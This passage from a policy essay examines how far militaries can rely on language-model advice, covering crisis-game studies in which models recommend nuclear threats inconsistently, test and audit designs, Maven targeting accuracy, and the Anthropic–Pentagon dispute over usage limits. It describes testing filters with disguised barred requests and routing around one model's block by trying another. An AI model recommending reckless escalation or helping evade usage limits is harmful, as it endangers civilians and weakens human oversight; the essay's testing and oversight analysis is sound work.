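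The largest gap in this research is how the person who receives the advice responds to it. A commander might reject a reckless suggestion, or automation bias might make it seem more reasonable than it is. In one game with people, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI and felt real pressure from its moves. But the model was their opponent rather than their adviser, so they had good reason to distrust it.

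### Which requests the evidence covers

In most of these tests, a model picked the best move from a list, so the evidence applies most directly to ranked recommendations. Jensen's results also show that a single answer is unreliable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the prompts about nuclear crises, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent advice isn't necessarily safe either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

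If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of ten, and five staff officers each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one, then show the commander only that answer. Logging every run would make this easy to detect.

The evidence is weaker for requests to list options. A model that would rank a nuclear threat first might still list four sensible alternatives, and a commander may want to see a forceful option in order to reject it. The danger is a list in which every option involves force, which these studies mostly didn't measure. They also provide almost no evidence about summaries. A summary could still make a commander more likely to escalate, for example by reporting that enemy ships left port but omitting that they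 turned back. Testing for that requires comparing summaries with their sources.

### A test before relying on a model

A force should test the exact system its staff will use, including its instructions, documents and settings, because Jensen and colleagues warn that these can change a model's behaviour. Retired officers could write 30 realistic crises, and testers could ask the system for options 20 times per crisis, in plain staff language. They would then repeat the 600 requests, changing one thing at a time, such as adding a deadline or a stated objective, or switching the language or country. If adding "within 12 hours" doubled the share of answers that recommended an attack, the force would know not to rely on the system's recommendations when time was short.

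Experienced officers should answer the same questions as the model, and reviewers should score all the answers for quality as well as restraint, without knowing which came from the model. *MA-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier research measured how models behave rather than whether they plan competently, and its own scoring rejects any plan with a serious enough fault. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns against judging plans mainly by enemy casualties or ground gained, since that can reward needless attrition. For legal questions, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) offers 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and reports "critical gaps" in tests of 21 commercial models.

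The last step is to test people with the model. Organisers could give officers a crisis scenario and randomly assign half of them to use the model. If 20 per cent of unaided officers chose to attack, a trial with 82 officers in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent. Those 164 officers are fewer than the 236 cadets who took the aircraft test at West Point. Some officers should receive a deliberately reckless recommendation, to measure how often they reject it. The force would have to repeat the model tests after every update, and the trial with officers whenever the model's answers had changed noticeably.

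## Where model outputs may be used at all

A model that recommends nuclear threats too readily in a crisis game may still summarise reports of ship movements well. A force can therefore keep a model that fails one test and limit what staff may do with its outputs.

### Task, consequence, conditions and weight

A task limit specifies which jobs a model may do. A force might allow it to summarise reports, require extra approval before it nominates targets, and forbid it to approve strikes. In practice, one system often does several jobs. Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets and also drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to a March 2026 article in Air Force Times. A military lawyer who starts from that draft is reading an argument from the same software that ranked the target. A task limit could let a model do either job but not both.

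Reliability also differs greatly between tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced those, but a force still can't assume that a model that summarises documents well will also give a bridge's weight limit correctly from its training data.

Limits by consequence depend on what a mistake could cause. The same model might plan routes for supply trucks with little review but play no part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Limits by condition apply in circumstances that testing did not cover, such as snow or an unfamiliar region.

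A limit by weight restricts how much an output may count. "Advice only" means that a person must turn the output into an order, which Maven already requires. "Never the sole basis for an identification" is stricter, but a weak second source would satisfy it, as with the second-source rule in the House bill. A better test is to remove the output from the target file and ask whether the remaining evidence would still justify the identification.

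### One sentence at five steps

Suppose the software analyzes 40 reports and writes that a walled compound is probably a vehicle depot, citing two field reports and an image from last week. Sensible limits would let staff use that assessment at some steps but not at others.

| What someone does with the sentence | Allowed? | If the sentence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst opens the two field reports | Yes | The analyst loses a few minutes |
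| A planner sends a drone to take a new image | Yes | The force wastes a flight, but the image may reveal the mistake |
| An analyst enters "vehicle depot" as the identification | No, unless the analyst reaches the same conclusion from the reports and image | Everyone who opens the file sees a false label |
| Staff assume that a depot is empty at night and forecast no civilian deaths | No | The forecast leaves out the people inside |
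| The commander relies on it to approve the strike | No | The strike may kill them |

The sentence becomes unusable at the third step, although its wording and accuracy have not changed. Until then, somebody will look at new evidence before acting, but later readers may never check what the label is based on.

Just Security sees little added risk when an analyst uses AI to sort satellite images and then verifies the result. It says nominations, strike recommendations and the study of people's daily routines are harder to classify.

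The third step also needs a firm limit because officers can mistake a copied output for new evidence. Suppose a compound like this has a 30 per cent chance of being a depot before anyone reads the reports, and the software is four times as likely to write that sentence if the compound is a depot as if it is not. The sentence raises the odds from 3:7 to 12:7, or 63 per cent. A briefing officer then pastes the sentence into a slide, and a targeting officer counts the slide as a second source. Multiplying by four again gives odds of 48:7, or 87 per cent, even though the slide adds no new evidence.

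### Maven's early accuracy figures

The early Maven accuracy figures above, 60 per cent against 84 per cent for human analysts, are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's accuracy dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. These figures are out of date because they describe Maven's computer vision before contractors added language models, but Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer public figures in August 2026.

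Even as history, the figures are hard to turn into a rule, because "60 per cent accuracy" could mean either the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its "tank" labels that were right. Missed tanks matter most when the software is searching an area, while false labels matter most when it is nominating a target. If the figure for bad conditions refers to labels, at least seven in ten of the objects that Maven labelled as tanks in those conditions were something else.

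A tool that is right three times in ten may still help analysts decide where to look. When conditions worsen, the rules should therefore narrow what the software may be used for instead of requiring it to be switched off. A well-tested system might nominate vehicles for vetting in clear weather, but in snow it could only suggest places to search.

As with referrals to a higher authority, the software's own confidence is a poor trigger for that change. An experimental Air Force targeting system in 2021 was correct roughly 25 per cent of the time while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who attributed the errors to training on the wrong data, called it "confidently wrong". A weather report or a map of the regions where testers have tried the model would be a safer trigger.

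Some conditions, such as camouflage, are harder to write into a rule. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Officers can't reliably switch to stricter limits when camouflage is present, because good camouflage goes unnoticed. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting suits large offensives against forces that aren't hidden. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the reporter leave the final strike decision to an operator, even though the invasion gives them strong reason to want speed.

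### What governments have ruled out

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) gave the most detailed US list of barred uses. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains that the framework divided regulated uses into three groups: prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses that needed minimum safeguards, and uses that affected federal staff. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), the framework prohibited uses that would violate constitutional rights and any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

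Two less well-known prohibitions mattered more for ordinary targeting. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people accountable for the estimate. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning readers that it was. With that warning, the targeting officer in the example would have known that the slide was not a second source.

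The high-impact group included outputs that served as a "principal basis" for certain risky decisions. This limits how much an output may count toward a decision better than "sole basis" does, because an output can still be the main reason for a decision after someone adds a token second source. Applying the limit still requires someone to judge what the main reason was.

The framework accompanied a Biden memorandum that Memorandum 11 replaced in June 2026, so it probably no longer binds agencies. Memorandum 11's prohibitions do not cover how a force identifies targets or estimates casualties.

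Governments agree most on keeping people in control of nuclear launch. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Senate's version of the 2027 bill went beyond a statement of policy to an outright ban. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 agreement is a treaty, and neither provides for inspections.

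These commitments mainly rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself. The word "informing" in the 2022 pledge also covers earlier steps, but the pledge only requires that humans be involved in them. A language model could still summarise the warning data or draft the list of responses that a president sees, and the crisis simulations suggest that the list could lean towards threats.

Britain says it will keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. It also rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". For most other uses, its directive on AI assigns a risk rating instead of listing what is forbidden. NATO's 2021 principles call for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. This in effect limits AI to specified tasks, but each member decides how to apply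 the limit.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a supplier may set its own limits on use. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it always had. In autumn 2025, the department had told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

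The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for different reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department to improve them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

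On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were understandable, but other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Under Secretary Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

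Neither limit covered target lists. Claude could rank targets for the Iran campaign without breaking Anthropic's policy, as long as people approved the strikes. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, the best-documented uses of Claude in Maven could have continued unchanged. The 2026 bills in Congress set similar limits. Just Security notes that most AI likely to affect civilians, including software for developing targets, falls outside their prohibitions.

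### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

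The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. At the hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the same two judges held, over the third's dissent, that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

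The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

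Neither ruling decides whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Judge Lin stressed that the department may choose any vendor, so even if Anthropic ultimately wins, the department would not have to buy a model with limits on its use.

### OpenAI's terms and the wider field

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot, so the clause alone rules out little.

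OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published wording supports this only in part. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive for the duty to test autonomous systems, but the clause on human control gives no date. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that only department policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons. If the department rewrote that policy, the two sides could disagree about which version applies.

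OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, operates its own filters, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in the cloud, so the company's limit on autonomous weapons is credible for such drones. The argument is weaker for weapons that stay connected.

After criticism of the deal, OpenAI added terms on 2 March that bar intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data. It also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

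These arrangements are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. In his risk memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. But according to undisputed evidence in California, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update it, which gives it more technical control than Anthropic had. The department may trust OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted the principle of all lawful use.

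Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of leading AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. This makes it easier to replace a faulty model, but it also weakens any limit that a single vendor sets. If one model blocks a request, an officer can try another model, unless every contract contains the same limit.

### Who should set the limits

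The government's best argument is about accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer defending a base against missiles should not have to phone a supplier. Wei and Shu argue more generally that the state must decide which kinds of output may inform which actions, because a vendor could otherwise narrow a commander's choices just by updating its terms.

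Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load for similar reasons, and an air force that ignores that limit endangers its own crews. Amodei also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

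The comparison with aircraft supports the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the limit on surveillance, because a more reliable model would remove the concern about weapons but worsen the one about surveillance. Congress should decide whether the government may assemble files on its citizens, and the answer should not depend on which company won the contract.

Makers should therefore state the tasks and conditions in which they have tested a model, and independent testers should check those statements. Legislators should decide which purposes are off limits, but so far they have left most of that work undone. Senator Mark Kelly said that Congress had not set a clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. Major General Steven Marks answered that every system must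 comply with the law of armed conflict. Until Congress acts, contract terms are among the few limits that the department can't rewrite alone, though it can escape them by changing suppliers.

### After someone copies the output

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits even inside the department's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as "purely contractual". The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores or see how the department used the model. OpenAI's filters can check requests and answers as they pass through its cloud, but neither company can track an answer once an officer pastes it into a slide.

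The ban on Anthropic showed how hard it is to restrict the use of model outputs. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about "Anthropic-assisted work product" that was already part of what they sold. If contractors can't tell how a total ban applies to past outputs, staff will find it even harder to limit the use of a single sentence in a summary.

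One remedy is to attach an identifier and a status, such as "lead only", to every output. The target database could then reject any "lead only" text entered in the field for identifications. This works while the text stays inside one system, but fails when someone retypes it, reads it aloud or sends it to an ally.

Restricting what can be entered in the identification field is more reliable, because no one has to trace copies of model outputs. The field could be limited to a link to an original image, intercept or field report, together with a named analyst's own conclusion. A briefing slide would not qualify, whoever wrote it. This rule would still need the checks on review depth described earlier.

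Merged data needs a different fix. Suppose a system averages two scores for a vehicle, 95 from an image model and 65 from radar, and flags anything above 75. The average is 80, so the vehicle appears on the screen as a threat, although the radar score alone would not have triggered the flag. If the software keeps both scores, it can recalculate without the model's score and warn that the flag depends on the model. If it stores only the 80, nobody can later apply a limit based on how much weight the model's score carried.

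Mistakes in a model's output matter more when the system reuses that output as input. Klare reported that Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists, so a mistaken damage summary could shape the next list before an analyst has read the summary. A limit on the use of summaries has to apply again each time the system reuses one.

### Evidence that a limit holds

OpenAI writes that it is "confident" its red lines will hold, but a test would be better evidence. On a separate network, people who know the rules could submit several hundred barred requests, some worded openly and others disguised as routine staff work, and count how many the filters stop. They should also include permitted requests, to detect a filter that blocks everything. A log with no blocked requests proves little, since it could mean that everyone obeyed or that the filter missed every violation.

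Auditors could check limits that depend on the weather by comparing the times of the software's nominations with weather records. If a rule forbids nominations in snow, there should be none during snowy hours.

A force could test whether summaries leak into target files by putting an unusual but accurate phrase in each of 200 summaries and later searching the files for those phrases. If phrases from 30 summaries appear as identifications with no original source attached, at least 15 per cent of the 200 summaries have leaked. The true share could be higher, because a search won't find paraphrases. Since the phrases are accurate, this test avoids the danger of planting errors in live work.

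Auditors could also draw 500 approved identifications, remove the AI outputs, and ask analysts who are new to the cases whether the rest of each file is enough to support the identification. If 40 files are not, the rule against relying on AI alone has failed in 8 per cent of the sample. An inspector general or similar official should run the audit, because the vendor may not have access to the files and the unit that compiled them should not audit its own work.

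A model's summary is hardest to detect as an influence when no file mentions it. An analyst may read "probably a vehicle depot" in the summary, open the original image, see a depot because they expect one, and cite only the image. A force could measure this effect by giving the same 100 cases to two groups of analysts and showing the summaries to only one group. Suppose the analysts without summaries identify 50 depots and those with summaries identify 80. If later checks confirm only ten of the additional 30, the summaries probably led analysts to 20 false identifications, even though every file cites an original source.
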